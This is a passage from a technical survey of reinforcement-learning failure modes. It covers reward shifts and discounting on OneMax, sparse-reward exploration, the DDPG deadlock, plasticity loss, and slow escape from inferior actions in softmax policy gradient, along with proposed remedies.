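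The optimism theory has another difficulty. Nearly every round of OneMax already has a negative reward, so estimates that start near zero are too high even without a shift. If optimism were enough, the original reward should have produced a fair amount of exploration by itself.

Still, the experiments don't rule out exploration as a contributing cause. When rewards are negative, raising γ also lowers the true values, from −63 to about −170 for λ = 1 in the last state. This makes the starting estimates more optimistic as well as correcting the objective. Negative shifts also do both, so the success of either fix could come from exploration, the corrected objective, or both. The larger policy changes under a shift don't settle the question either, because an agent with a different goal would also change its policy.

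A cleaner test would start the network with high estimates and leave the rewards and γ alone. If the agent still ended at λ = 1, optimism would not be the cure. Another test would keep the shift but cancel its effect on episode length. At γ = 0.99 and b = −3, this takes an extra reward of −297 on the final step, which is the discounted sum of the shifts the agent avoids by finishing. Policies would then rank as they do without the shift, but the network's initial estimates would still be far too high. Nguyen and colleagues report neither test.

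Combining the two fixes, the adaptive shift and γ = 1, causes a different problem. At n = 100, the adaptive shift with γ = 0.99 gave a best runtime of 544 and an area of 0.34 between the learning curve and the baseline. With γ = 1, the best runtime rose only to 563, but the area rose to 4.26, close to the 4.32 of the original failing agents. At n = 50 and n = 300, the adaptive shift with γ = 1 had the largest area of any combination of reward and γ tested.

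The researchers suspected that the values had become unstable, because b/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1. To check, they measured the size of the network's gradients. The gradients were large early in training at every γ from 0.99 up to 1, but then settled at similar levels. Since γ = 0.99 worked well and higher settings of γ did not, gradient size alone can't explain the difference. The values could not have become infinite in this task either, because the shift stops when the episode ends.

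The changed goal may be part of the reason. At γ = 1, a shift of −3 makes the agent minimise the number of evaluations plus three times the number of rounds. The penalty for a round with λ = 8 is normally 13 times that for a round with λ = 1, but with the shift it is only 4 times as large. Early in a run, when small values of λ are efficient, this lower ratio favours values that are too large. This could plausibly explain why the best policy was somewhat slower, but it doesn't obviously explain why training went so badly for so long.

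Combining the shift with a higher γ isn't always harmful. Nguyen and colleagues tested an adaptive shift with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9998 when the agent controlled four settings instead of one. In their better design, the network had a separate group of outputs for each setting, which reduced the number of outputs from 2,401 to 28. At n = 500, this design took 6.84 evaluations per bit with neither fix, 5.95 with the shift, 4.93 with the higher γ and 4.81 with both. Using both was also best at n = 100, and at n = 200 it tied with the higher γ alone. The results suggest that γ mattered more than the shift at n = 200 and n = 500. However, they describe the best policy from five runs, so they don't show whether training was steady.

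PPO's results are harder to explain. With the original reward at n = 100, its best runtime was 667 evaluations at γ = 0.99 and 664 at γ = 1, so it stayed near the λ = 1 policy even when the objective no longer favoured that policy. Dividing the reward by n helped somewhat, and removing the discount then reduced the best policy's runtime from 640 to 597 evaluations, almost level with the baseline. But at n = 300 removing the discount made the best policy slightly worse, and the learning curves at n = 100 showed no clear benefit.

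Nguyen and colleagues blame noisy returns. They ran the baseline policy thousands of times and compared runs of equal length. The variance of the returns stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 but grew steeply with run length at γ = 1. Suppose that in the last state the agent tries λ = 8 once and then returns to λ = 1. Without discounting, this saves about 13 evaluations on average, but the number of evaluations needed to finish with λ = 1 has a standard deviation of about 171. At γ = 0.99 the standard deviation is only about 30, but discounting makes λ = 8 slightly worse than λ = 1.

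PPO has ways to reduce this noise, including a second network that predicts returns. The researchers tried relying more heavily on those predictions and using a variant of PPO designed for high variance, without success. Noise is still a plausible cause, but neither discounting nor exploration alone explains PPO's failure.

### Why the scale of the rewards matters

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is safer than adding a constant, because it preserves the ranking of policies however long the episode lasts. Dividing the rewards by n therefore couldn't correct the objective at γ = 0.99, though it helped DDQN find good policies early. Without the discount, that advantage shrank to about 10 evaluations at n = 100.

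In basic gradient methods, multiplying every reward by ten makes the updates ten times as large. Sun and colleagues show for one policy-gradient method that dividing the learning rate by ten cancels this change exactly. The OneMax agents used the Adam optimiser, which already corrects for much of the gradient's overall size. Large rewards can still delay learning with Adam, because the network's outputs start near zero and have to change much more to reach a value of −63 than −0.63.

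Many implementations also cap the size of each gradient. Large rewards make the cap take effect more often, and if the policy and the value predictions share one cap, large prediction errors can shrink the policy's update.

Scaling down the rewards doesn't shrink an entropy bonus. PPO's formula adds β times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. With seven equally likely actions, the entropy is about 1.95, so β = 0.05 gives a bonus of about 0.1. That is small beside the original penalty of 1 for a round with λ = 1. Dividing the rewards by 100 reduces the penalty to 0.01, about a tenth of the bonus. In this formula, dividing the rewards by 100 has the same effect on the balance between reward and bonus as multiplying β by 100.

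Implementation details can remove this effect. The PPO agents on OneMax normalised their advantages, rescaling them to a standard spread before each policy update, so the scale of the rewards no longer affected that part of the update. The researchers also tried dividing the rewards by the standard deviation of the accumulated returns, a common practice with PPO, and saw no noticeable improvement.

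Unlike scaling, clipping individual rewards can change which policy is best. In Atari games, programmers often replace each reward with its sign, so that 10 points and 500 points both become 1. Wan and colleagues note that researchers then train agents on the clipped rewards but score them on the original ones. On OneMax, clipping would turn almost every reward into −1, whether the round used one evaluation or fifty, so the agent would learn to finish in as few rounds as possible. In the last state, this favours large values such as λ = 32, which needs about 166 evaluations on average, nearly twice as many as λ = 8.

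### Subtracting the average reward

Constant offsets can also slow learning in tasks that never end, where they can't change the best policy. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states in a loop. One transition gives a reward of 3 and the others give 0, so the average reward is 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the states have values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The useful information is in the differences of about 1 or 2, but the network also has to learn the shared value of about 100, and small errors in that shared value can hide the differences.

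To fix this, they estimate the average reward and subtract it from every reward. In the example, the values become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. Adding a constant c to the original rewards then has no lasting effect, because the average also rises by c. A running average works when the agent learns from its current behaviour. If it learns from data that another policy collected, that average is for the wrong policy, so the researchers developed a version that adjusts the estimate using the errors in the value predictions.

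Wan and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with simulated robots and six Atari games that they had changed into continuing tasks. They used five algorithms, including DQN and PPO. All five did poorly when the discount factor γ was large or when the rewards shared a constant offset. Centring the rewards improved results in many tasks without hurting the others, and it made the algorithms insensitive to offsets. Performance still fell as γ approached 1, though much less sharply than without centring. In the smaller tasks of the earlier study, a high γ with centring had mainly affected how fast the agents learned.

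These results support part of the reward-shift theory, since they show that adding a constant to the reward can affect learning even when it doesn't change the goal. But they suggest that large offsets often make learning harder. A theory based only on optimism would not predict this for negative offsets.

Centring would be risky on OneMax. The average reward there is negative, so subtracting it adds a positive constant to every round's reward. For an agent that always chooses λ = 1, the average over a run at n = 100 is about −0.93, so centring would add about 0.93 and leave most rounds with almost no penalty. This is close to the shift of +1, under which DDQN's best policy took 681 evaluations.

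## Sparse rewards: when there is nothing to learn from

In OneMax, the agents received a reward every round, so they always had something to learn from, even if those rewards led them to a slow policy. When rewards are sparse, an agent can't tell good behaviour from bad until it happens to earn one.

### A chain with one reward

Suppose a task takes N steps, and each step offers two actions, one right and one wrong. A wrong move ends the episode and sends the agent back to the start. N right moves in a row earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. An agent that moves at random succeeds with probability

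½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2⁻ᴺ

in each episode. For N = 10, that is one episode in 1,024. For N = 30, it is one in 1,073,741,824. A computer that runs 1,000 episodes per second would need about a second on average for the shorter chain and 12 days for the longer one. Every additional step doubles the wait.

Near misses don't help. An episode with 29 right moves and one wrong move has a return of 0, and so does an episode that fails immediately. All the errors and advantages are zero, as in the corridor without a coin, so the policy doesn't change. (Language-model training has a similar problem when every sampled answer to a prompt gets the same reward.)

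One success isn't enough to solve the task, because simple Q-learning then raises only its estimate for the last move. To raise the estimate for the move before it, the agent has to make 29 right moves by luck, and then 28 for the move before that. Altogether this takes about 2³¹ episodes, twice as many as the first success takes. Agents that store past steps and train on them repeatedly can avoid most of the wait after the first success, but they still have to wait for that success.

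The chain is hard because only one sequence of moves out of a billion earns anything. The delay before the reward matters much less. If either action were right at every step, the agent would earn the reward in its first episode, and Q-learning would carry the value back to the start in about 30 episodes.

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, studied this difference mathematically. In their model, an agent learns to end up at a target and gets most of its reward for finishing close to it. If d is the agent's distance from the target, measured in units of the target's effective size, the pull toward the target is proportional to

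d × e^(−d²/2)

At d = 5 the pull is about 33,000 times weaker than at d = 1, so learning time grows exponentially with the initial distance. The number of time steps hardly affects learning time in this model, where only the sum of the agent's moves matters and one bad move can cancel out another, but in the chain every extra step is another chance to fail.

The frequency of rewards is also an unreliable guide to how hard a task is. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) reports that more frequent rewards could lower an agent's success rate. It also reports that methods designed to discover subgoals did no better than general ones when reaching a subgoal earned no reward.

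### Random steps and directed exploration

Most agents explore by adding randomness to each step separately, so they need a long run of lucky choices to reach a distant reward. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a diver in a grid of N rows and N columns. The diver starts at the top left and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. A chest at the bottom right holds either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and the diver reaches it only by going right every time. As *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) notes, the action that moves the diver right differs from cell to cell, which rules out shortcuts such as always choosing the same action.

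Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N. The penalty is tiny compared with the treasure, but at first it is the only feedback the agent can learn from. Like the coin in the corridor, it steers an ε-greedy agent away from the better reward, so the agent explores even less effectively than a random one. Osband and colleagues put the expected learning time for this kind of exploration on the order of 2ᴺ episodes.

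Directed exploration takes into account what the agent doesn't know yet. An optimistic agent, for example, assumes that the chest contains treasure until it finds out otherwise. It moves right in every cell where it knows which action does that, and guesses in new cells. In each episode, the agent therefore repeats the moves it has already worked out and adds at least one more, so it learns the best policy within N episodes. It makes progress without any useful rewards because it can see which cell each action leads to.

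The same strategy works on the chain. Each wrong guess uses up one episode and reveals the right move, and half the guesses are wrong on average.

| N | Average episodes to first success, random moves | Average episodes to first success, repeating known moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 11 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 16 |

The negative reward shift that helped on OneMax would backfire on this chain, because failing on the first step would end the penalties soonest.

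In larger tasks, an agent can't keep a list of the moves it has worked out. Osband and colleagues propose that, at the start of each episode, the agent randomly draw one set of value estimates that fits the data so far and follow it until the episode ends. The estimates vary most where the agent has little data, so some draws put a high value on a distant, unvisited state. The agent then heads for that state for the whole episode instead of changing its plan at every step.

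Recent results on the diver's task show how much this can help. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, trained a single network on a mixture of real steps and invented ones with random rewards between 0 and 1. The invented steps keep the values of unexplored cells high and varied. They lose influence as the agent encounters surprising real data, so thousands of uneventful steps don't outweigh them.

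With N = 20, ordinary DQN never found the treasure in 10 runs of 10,000 episodes each. Random play would have had less than a 10% chance of finding it across all those runs combined. The new method solved the task in all 10 runs. On average, it first reached the treasure after about 400 episodes and settled on the best policy after about 600. An older method that trains 20 networks took about 5,200 episodes. Without the invented steps, the new method failed in every run, so resampling unrewarded experience was not enough. At N = 50, where random play would need about 10¹⁵ episodes, the full method took 1,925. However, it drew its invented steps from a complete list of the grid's cells, an advantage that few realistic tasks provide. In *Delightful Exploration* (2026), ε-greedy also fell behind rapidly as the grid got deeper, while a different directed method lost much less reward.

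Novelty bonuses have a more mixed record. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained PPO agents to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, with a reward only at the end. After 3,000 episodes, the agents succeeded 99.8% of the time on a 5 × 5 grid but only 2.3% of the time on an 8 × 8 grid. With a random network distillation bonus added, they succeeded no more than 1% of the time on the larger grid at any of the three bonus sizes tested, and the two larger bonuses also ruined performance on the small grid. Longer training might have helped, but agents given extra, hand-written rewards for intermediate steps reached 100% success in the same number of episodes.

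### When the agent finds the reward but can't use it

All these methods are meant to help an agent find the reward. But a 2019 study of the deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) algorithm showed that an agent can find the reward regularly and still fail to learn from it.

DDPG is for continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies. Q-learning would have to find the best of infinitely many actions at every step, so DDPG trains two networks. The actor chooses an action, π(s), and the critic estimates its value, Q(s, a). The critic learns from the target

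r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

which assumes that the actor will choose the next action. The actor then changes its action in whichever direction the critic's estimate rises. If the estimate doesn't change when the action changes slightly, the actor gets no update.

*The Problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) tests DDPG on a task that looks impossible to fail. The agent starts at position 0 on a line and can move up to 0.1 in either direction at each step. Any move that takes it below 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so any first step to the left succeeds, however small.

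With DDPG's usual exploration noise, 94% of runs learned the task. Making 10% of the actions completely random gave every policy at least a 5% chance of success on the first step of each episode, but about 1% of the 10,000 runs still failed after 100,000 steps. In every failed run, the actor always moved right as far as it could, even though rewarded steps kept arriving in its training data. After a failed episode of 50 steps, the agent trained on 5,000 stored samples, and about six of them contained a reward.

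The agent gets stuck in four stages:

1. **The actor drifts.** The critic's initial estimates are close to zero but not perfectly flat, and the actor follows whatever slope they have. When the researchers removed all rewards, the actor still moved quickly to one of the limits, 0.1 or −0.1. Suppose that it ends up at 0.1, always moving right.
2. **The critic becomes piecewise constant.** It learns a value of 1 for actions that earn the reward immediately and 0 for all others. For example, a move from 0.05 to 0.02 brings the agent closer to the reward, but the critic assumes that the actor will then go right again, so it gives the move a value of 0. Q-learning would assume the best next action and give it a value of γ.
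3. **The gradient disappears.** Around the action the actor has chosen, 0.1, the critic's estimates are all 0. A small change in the action makes no difference to the estimate, so the gradient is zero.
4. **The actor stops.** As long as the actor doesn't change, the critic's targets don't change either. The critic already predicts every reward in the data correctly, so its error is also zero.

More rewarded examples can't break this cycle. In one experiment, an ideal policy chose every action after the first 20,000 steps, while the agent kept learning from the results. Runs that were already stuck did not recover.

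The agent was more likely to learn the task if it happened to find a reward early. It learned the task in every run where it found its first reward within 50 steps, which was 63% of runs. It succeeded in 96% of the runs where the first reward came later, and in 87% of those with no reward in the first 1,600 steps.

The actor drifts to the right in about half of all runs. The theory predicts that these runs will fail, but far fewer do. The actor usually recovers because neural networks turn the sharp step between 0 and 1 into a slope that it can follow back to the reward. In a failed run that the researchers examined, the critic's values dipped between the actor's choice and the rewarded actions, so the slope led away from the reward.

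### Do later algorithms avoid the deadlock?

DDPG dates from 2015, and some of its successors do better. Matheron and colleagues tested soft actor-critic (SAC), whose actor assigns probabilities to a range of actions, and it quickly solved the task in all runs. So did a version of DDPG that samples 100 actions and moves the actor toward the one with the highest estimated value. Both methods evaluate actions well away from the current choice, so they can find a reward beyond the flat region.

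The sampling version also did better on a simulated running robot that earned a reward only above a certain speed. The researchers then let a well-trained policy take over in one episode in 20, so that the data always contained good behaviour. DDPG improved but still didn't fully solve the task, which suggests that exploration was not its only problem there.

TD3, a successor to DDPG, has two critics and several other improvements, but its actor still follows a critic's slope. Matheron and colleagues argue that TD3 can get stuck in the same way, though they didn't test it. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers this mechanism as a partial explanation for why one reward function didn't speed up its TD3 agent.

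Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in TD3 in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*. Their critics' value estimates had several peaks, and the actor climbed a nearby one even when another was much higher. They reduced the problem by training several actors and choosing the action with the highest estimated value. They expect SAC to have a version of this problem too, so it may still do badly with a bad critic even though it succeeded on the simple task.

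Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, changed DDPG itself to average the critic's values over randomly shifted actions, which turns a sudden step into a slope. Their version clearly beat DDPG on most tasks with coarse, step-like rewards. The size of the shifts matters, though. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16% of the shifts from the stuck actor's first action reach the rewarded region. With a standard deviation of 0.02, only about three in ten million do, and the slope practically disappears.

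### Losing a reward after finding it

An agent can also learn well at first and later move to a region where all rewards are zero. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained agents to bid in repeated auctions against a competitor who always bid 5. Bids below 5 lost and earned nothing. The winner paid its own bid, so lower winning bids earned more. Learning therefore pushed the agents' bids down toward 5, and a slightly oversized update could push them below it.

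Getting back is much harder. The agents started with an average bid of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and they learned from batches of 250 bids. If the average falls to 3 with the same spread, fewer than one batch in 100 contains a winning bid. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, multiplies each update by the return, so a batch in which every return is zero produces an update of exactly zero.

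At one learning rate, all three actor-critic runs improved substantially, then dropped to almost no reward and stayed there. Limiting the size of each update kept REINFORCE at a high reward in every run, but some actor-critic runs still collapsed. Near one collapse, the critic's errors had made worse bids look better. The agents started out winning, so poor initial exploration can't explain these failures. The reward function didn't favour the final policy either, whereas the discounted objective in OneMax did.

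### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A long wait for the first reward can also damage the network. While all rewards are zero, the agent keeps training the network to predict zero. The network can do this by shrinking its features, the outputs of its last hidden layer, until they are nearly the same for every state. When a reward finally arrives, it is then hard to raise the predicted value of one state without raising the others. Many networks also use units that output zero for any negative input. A unit that outputs zero for every state gets no gradient, so further training may not make it active again.

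Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, call this declining ability to fit new targets "capacity loss". Later papers usually call it "plasticity loss". To study it without a game or an exploration problem, they trained networks to map 1,000 images of handwritten digits to arbitrary numbers produced by another, randomly initialised network. After a fixed amount of training, they replaced these targets with new ones and continued training from the current weights, for 30 rounds in total.

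The networks fitted the new targets less and less well, even though the same random process generated the targets each time and later rounds should have been no harder than earlier ones. The smallest networks declined the most. Very large networks, with about a million parameters for the 1,000 images, improved.

Signs of the same problem appeared in Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, several agents' features collapsed until the agents could barely tell one state from another. This didn't happen in Pong, where every point brings a reward. On a version of Pong with sparser rewards, one agent began to learn only after its features had recovered from a collapse.

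They then added extra outputs to the network and penalised the network when these outputs moved away from targets based on their initial values. This preserved more of the original features. A double DQN agent that had earned nothing in Montezuma's Revenge made progress with the same ε-greedy exploration, so it had failed earlier partly because it did not learn from what it found. However, the penalty slowed learning in some other games, and agents with healthy features could still fail for other reasons.

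More recent work links the problem to network design as well as to the rewards. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large, fully connected networks developed more inactive units and weaker gradients during training, and needed periodic resets to keep learning. Large networks with many connections removed mostly avoided these problems.

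In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents on three simulated control tasks with different amounts of noise. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training, and methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks. In the hardest noisy settings, however, unstable value updates became the main cause of failure.

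## Early commitment to an inferior action

An agent can also stall when rewards are frequent, its network can still learn and the reward function favours the policy the designer wants. Policy-gradient methods have this problem even in a task with one state, known rewards and no sampling noise. The agent commits early to a fairly good action and then takes thousands of updates to switch to a better one.

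### Why a good but rare action grows slowly

Many policy-gradient agents give each action a score, called a logit, and turn the logits θ into probabilities with the softmax formula:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ_b e^θ(b)

In a one-state task, known as a bandit, the agent tries to maximise its average reward, J = Σ_b π(b) r(b). Raising θ(a) slightly increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and reduces every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Weighting these changes by the rewards gives the gradient:

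∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ_b π(b) r(b) = π(a) [r(a) − J]

The term in brackets is the action's advantage. Each logit therefore changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, so the logit of an excellent action barely changes if the agent hardly ever takes that action.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the consequences with a three-action example in which the average reward starts at 0.149.

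| Action | Reward | Starting probability | Advantage | Logit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.851 | 0.0085 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.751 | 0.0376 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.049 | −0.0461 |

The best action has the largest advantage, but the middle action starts out five times as likely, so the middle action's logit rises more than four times as fast as the best action's. With a step size of 0.4, the agent needed over 7,000 updates to escape from the middle action. When the two actions swapped starting probabilities, the agent's policy was close to optimal after 100 updates.

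Applying the rule repeatedly from the bad start gives roughly this path:

| Updates | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 0.149 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 80% | 18% | 0.76 |
| 250 | 0.8% | 98% | 1.0% | 0.893 |
| 1,900 | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.8996 |

A plot of average reward would make this run look finished after a few hundred updates. Meanwhile, the probability of the best action rises to about 3%, then falls below its starting value.

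The best action's probability falls because the agent still occasionally takes the worst action. This pulls the average reward below 0.9, the middle action's reward, and gives the middle action a positive advantage. That advantage is tiny, but the update to the middle action's logit is scaled by the action's probability, which is close to 1, so almost all of the advantage goes into raising the logit. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*.

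The gaps between the rewards determine how large the slow region is. When the middle action has nearly all the probability, its logit rises at about 0.8 π(worst) − 0.1 π(best), while the best action's logit rises at about 0.1 π(best). The best action gains on the middle one only when it is at least four times as likely as the worst. The general condition is

π(best) / π(worst) ≥ [r(middle) − r(worst)] / (2 [r(best) − r(middle)])

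The required ratio would be 0.4 if the middle action were worth 0.5, and 44.5 if it were worth 0.99. The agent therefore stays longer with a second-best action that is close in value to the best one, although it also loses less by doing so.

### How long the agent can stay stuck

Mei and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients and a suitable step size, the agent eventually reaches the best policy. In a bandit, its shortfall in average reward after t updates is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has had so far. If all K actions start equally likely, c is at least 1/K, so the bound for three actions is 45/t. In the run above, c falls to about 0.004 and the bound is over 300,000/t. Starting with equal probabilities avoids the trap here only because there is one state and the gradient is exact.

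In longer tasks, an equal start may not help. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed tasks with at most three actions per state, and again gave the agent exact gradients. For γ above 0.96 and a large enough number of states |S|, the number of updates needed just to get reasonably close to the best policy is at least proportional to

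|S|^(2^(k/(1 − γ)))

where k is a positive constant. The main part of each task is a chain of states whose length is proportional to the effective horizon. Each state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed two states earlier in the chain. If one state takes 1,000 updates, the next three at that spacing take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion, ignoring constants. These tasks are deliberately extreme, so the result doesn't show that ordinary tasks behave this way.

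*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) explains how such delays can build up. As in the corridor, the action that looks best in a state depends on how the agent behaves afterwards, so the agent may learn the wrong action early and have to unlearn it. For a test case with two actions, the paper proves that after n updates toward one action, softmax policy gradient needs more than n updates toward the other to make the two equally likely again.

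They also studied an update that raises the logit of the action with the highest estimated value, even if that action is rare. With a learning rate of 1, it can undo 10,000 updates in about 12. But it can temporarily lower the agent's average reward. A modified version avoids this drop, but they list both versions as incompatible with updates from sampled actions.

Natural policy gradient rescales the ordinary gradient. For a softmax policy, this removes the factor π(a) from the rate at which action a's logit changes. The method's guaranteed upper bound on learning time doesn't depend on the number of states. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the practical success of related methods such as PPO, although PPO still stalled on OneMax.

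Real agents have to estimate the gradient from sampled actions, which adds another way to commit too early. A few lucky rewards can make an inferior action dominant before the agent has tried the best one often enough. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proved that the total reward lost grows only slowly over n steps if the learning rate is at most

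Δ_min² / (120 Δ_max log(nK))

where Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps between the best action's reward and an inferior one's. For the three rewards above and a million steps, this limit is about 0.000006, compared with the 0.4 that worked with exact gradients. The constant may be overly cautious, but the dependence on the square of the smallest gap is probably real. In a continuous-time version of the problem, Lattimore found cases where a learning rate above a certain multiple of Δ_min² makes the agent keep losing reward at a steady rate over long runs.

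*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that sampled softmax policy gradient eventually converges at any constant learning rate. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this to some policies whose actions share parameters. These results are compatible with Lattimore's, because an agent that is guaranteed to find the best action eventually can still keep choosing a worse one for longer than any realistic training run.

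### Entropy regularisation

In the bandit, entropy regularisation adds a bonus of −τ log π(a) to the reward of each action, where τ sets the strength of the regularisation. At τ = 0.1, an action with a probability of 0.4% gets a bonus of about 0.55. That is far more than the 0.1 difference in reward between the best action and the middle one, so the agent is much less likely to abandon the best action.

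Mei and colleagues proved that with an entropy bonus of weight τ, policy gradient using exact gradients converges exponentially fast, but to a different policy. This policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(r(a)/τ). At τ = 0.1, it chooses the best action 73% of the time and the middle one 27%, for an average reward of 0.973. At τ = 1, it chooses the best action only 43% of the time.

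A smaller τ reduces this bias but can make learning much slower. One solution is to train with the bonus until the best action is the most likely, then remove the bonus. However, the guaranteed length of the first stage grows in proportion to e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at τ = 0.02. The designer also has to guess when to switch, because the required time depends on the unknown gap between the top two rewards. Mei and colleagues also considered shrinking τ gradually but had only partial results.

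The bonus also depends only on how rare an action is, not on whether the agent knows enough about it. Mei and colleagues therefore see it mainly as an aid to optimisation rather than a solution to exploration. This fits the OneMax results, where larger bonuses made PPO's policies more varied but not reliably better.

### The gated policy gradient

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, leaves the reward unchanged and reweights the updates. Each sampled action's update is multiplied by a gate

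w = 1 / (1 + e^(−χ/T)), with χ = A(a) × log(1/π(a))

where T is a temperature, normally 1. Osband calls χ "delight". A rare action that does well has a gate near 1, a rare action that does badly has a gate near 0, and a common action has a gate near ½.

Bad actions matter because a softmax update that lowers a bad action's logit also raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities. If the middle action has 98% of the probability, it gets nearly all of that increase. The table shows the gate's effect at the policy the ordinary method reached after 250 updates.

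| Action | Ordinary logit speed | Gate | Gated logit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.0008 | 0.63 | 0.0005 |
| Middle | 0.0069 | 0.50 | −0.0003 |
| Worst | −0.0078 | 0.02 | −0.0002 |

The middle action's logit now falls while the best action's rises. At the original starting policy, the gate makes little difference, and the middle action still gains about four times as fast as the best action. The gate helps mostly later, when the middle action dominates.

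Mei and Osband analyse the limit T → 0, which discards every update with a negative advantage. Near an inferior action j, and provided the best action has at least 1/K of the remaining probability ε, they bound the escape time by

(4K / (Δε)) × log(π(j) / π(best))

where Δ is the reward gap between the best action and j. The time runs until the best action is as likely as j or the policy leaves the region that the theorem covers.

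The paper describes this bound as logarithmic in the initial probability ratio, but ε also appears in its denominator. If all the other actions become ten times rarer, the bound grows more than tenfold. For the policy after 250 updates, the formula gives about 33,000 units of time, while the ordinary gradient's entire escape took about 2,800 (7,000 updates of 0.4 each). The bound alone therefore doesn't show that the gate is faster in this example.

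The analysis shows a much smaller slow region. The condition for being in it changes from π(best) < 4π(worst) to roughly π(best) < 4π(worst)². When the worst action has a probability of 1%, the threshold for π(best) drops from 4% to 0.04%. Mei and Osband treat the remaining region as having zero area and use this to prove convergence. But the inequality defines a thin region with positive area, so that step of the proof is incomplete.

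Experiments give more direct evidence that the gated method escapes faster. From the same bad start in the three-action example, it escaped much sooner than the ordinary method. Another test reduced the gap between the top two rewards from 0.5 to 0.01. As the gap shrank, the ordinary method's escape time grew faster than 1/gap, while the gated method's grew roughly in proportion to 1/gap.

In another experiment, a neural network first learned to label every handwritten digit with the same wrong number, then had to recover using only rewards for correct answers. The longer the bad training had lasted, the worse the ordinary method did after 10,000 recovery steps, while the gated method's error stayed about the same.

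### What the gate can get wrong

The gate can prevent learning when states share parameters. Mei and Osband give an example with two equally likely states and a single parameter that sets the probability p of a risky action in both. The risky action earns 10 in one state and −100 in the other, and the alternative earns 0 in both. The average reward is −45p, so the agent should never take the risky action. Ordinary policy gradient learns this, but the zero-temperature gate discards the update from the −100 reward because its advantage is negative. The agent settles at p = 1/11, with an average reward of about −4.1. At T = 1, it can settle at a slightly worse policy, near p = 0.116.

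Noisy rewards can also make a policy favor an action that is no better than average. Suppose an action has a probability of 1% and gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the policy's average reward is 0. Ordinary updates from the two rewards cancel out on average. The delight gate weights the +1 updates by 0.99 and the −1 updates by 0.01, so on average the action becomes more likely. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) identifies rare actions with highly variable rewards as a case where delight fails.

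The scale of the rewards matters here too. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) describes the method as deliberately biased and more sensitive than ordinary policy gradient to the scale and baseline of the advantage. In the three-action example, dividing all rewards by 100 would bring every gate close to ½, so the update would be nearly the same as the ordinary one at half speed.

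### Sampling from an older policy

Another remedy is to update the data-collecting policy less often. In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that train in stages, sampling from one fixed policy for several updates before switching to the latest version. With enough updates per stage, each action's new probability approaches its old probability multiplied by r(a)/J. In the three-action example, the best action's probability relative to the middle one then grows by a factor of 1.0/0.9 ≈ 1.11 per stage. The best action starts one-fifth as likely as the middle one and catches up after 16 complete stages, without first falling further behind.

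If there are K actions and the best one starts with a small probability x, the ordinary method can provably stay trapped on an inferior action for at least on the order of x^−(K−1) updates. Sampling a new policy about every 1/x updates reduces this to the order of (1/x) log(1/x). For three actions and x = 0.01, these figures are 10,000 and about 460 updates, ignoring constants.

The analysis covers only bandits with positive average rewards, and the method is sensitive to adding a constant to every reward. In the example, adding 10 would reduce the gain per stage from 11% to less than 1%.

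### When learning one skill delays another

An agent can also commit too early to one part of a task. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studied agents that must learn several skills with shared parameters. Progress on one skill can undo progress on another, and the agent learns most from the skills that already earn rewards. Together, these effects can make the agent learn one skill at a time, with a plateau before each new one.

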